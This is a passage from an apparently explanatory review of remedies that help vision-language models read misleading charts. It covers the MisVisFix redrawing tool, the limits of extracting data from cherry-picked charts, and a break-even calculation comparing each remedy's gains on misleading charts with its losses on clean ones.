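The paper's headline figure is an overall gain of 10.5 points on PlotQA, from 41.7% to 52.2%. The starting score is higher than the model's score on any single misleader, so the overall scores must include clean charts. The 10.5-point gain therefore combines larger gains on misleading charts with a loss of almost 11 points on clean ones.

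### Repairing the chart for a human reader

*MisVisFix* redraws charts to help people check them. A user uploads an image, and Claude 3.7 extracts the data. Claude and GPT-4.5 then each check the chart against a list of 74 known faults, explain what they find and write code for a corrected version. If the code fails, the system sends the error message back to the model for another try. The user sees both corrected charts beside the original and can ask for changes. Users who have the original data can upload it, which avoids the extraction problem.

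On 450 charts, the tool detected faults with an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.69 for the same models without the structured prompts. Four-fifths of these charts were misleading, so a larger share of the tool's warnings would be false in ordinary reading, where fewer charts are misleading. The corrected charts fixed 82.5% of the faults, but that figure counts repaired designs. A chart with a repaired design can still show wrong values, as the redrawn charts in Tonglet and colleagues' study did.

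Five visualization experts who tried the tool liked it but found that it sometimes flagged accepted conventions, such as axes in financial charts that deliberately don't start at zero. The tool takes two to three minutes to analyse one chart, which may be acceptable for a journalist checking a chart before publication but is slow for a model answering questions in conversation.

### Faults that recovered data cannot repair

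The more successful methods all recover the data, or at least the rules for reading it, and rely on these more than on the chart's appearance. They can't restore data that the designer left out. For example, InternVL extracted correct tables from four of six charts of cherry-picked data, but those tables had the same omissions as the charts.

When Chen and colleagues tested models without any remedy, charts with manipulated data had the lowest accuracy of the four groups of misleaders (29.7%) and the highest share of trap answers (42.1%). For cherry-picking, that share was 52.2%.

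Shuffled categories are easier to repair. *MisVisFix* uses a prompt that makes a model extract the data and sort it before answering. With this prompt, Claude 3.7 answered 51 of the 53 questions on VLAT, the test of ordinary chart reading, so a model can work from extracted data and still read clean charts well. The paper doesn't report the same model's score with a plain prompt, so the effect of the three steps is unclear.

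ChartCynics checks whether a chart contains enough information, but its overall scores don't show how often the check works on cherry-picked charts. A method that only extracts the data and redraws the chart could even make it more misleading by presenting incomplete data in a flawless design.

### When the gain outweighs the cost

Whether a remedy helps overall depends on how many of the charts it meets are misleading. If it adds $g$ points of accuracy on misleading charts and costs $l$ points on clean ones, it improves average accuracy only when the share of misleading charts is above

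$$\frac{l}{g+l}.$$

The next table applies this to the scores from Tonglet and colleagues' comparison.

| Remedy and model | Gain on misleading charts | Loss on clean charts | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table alone, Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.6 | 7.3 | 27% |
| Table alone, Ovis1.6-9B | 15.4 | 8.9 | 37% |
| Table alone, InternVL2.5-8B | 20.3 | 4.9 | 19% |
| Redrawn chart, Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.8 | 2.4 | 20% |
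| Redrawn chart, Ovis1.6-9B | 14.7 | 3.3 | 18% |
| Redrawn chart, InternVL2.5-8B | 2.1 | 4.9 | 70% |

These shares are rough because the smaller losses are uncertain, but they are still high. If 5% of charts were misleading, answering every question from a table would lower Ovis's average accuracy by almost 8 points, despite its large gain on the misleading charts.

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If being misled did three times as much harm as an ordinary misreading, the break-even share for Qwen2-VL with the table alone would fall from 27% to 11%. Applying the remedy only to charts that a detector flags would also lower the share. With o3's detection rates on Misviz, the share would be about 12% if the remedy works equally well on the charts o3 flags and the ones it misses.
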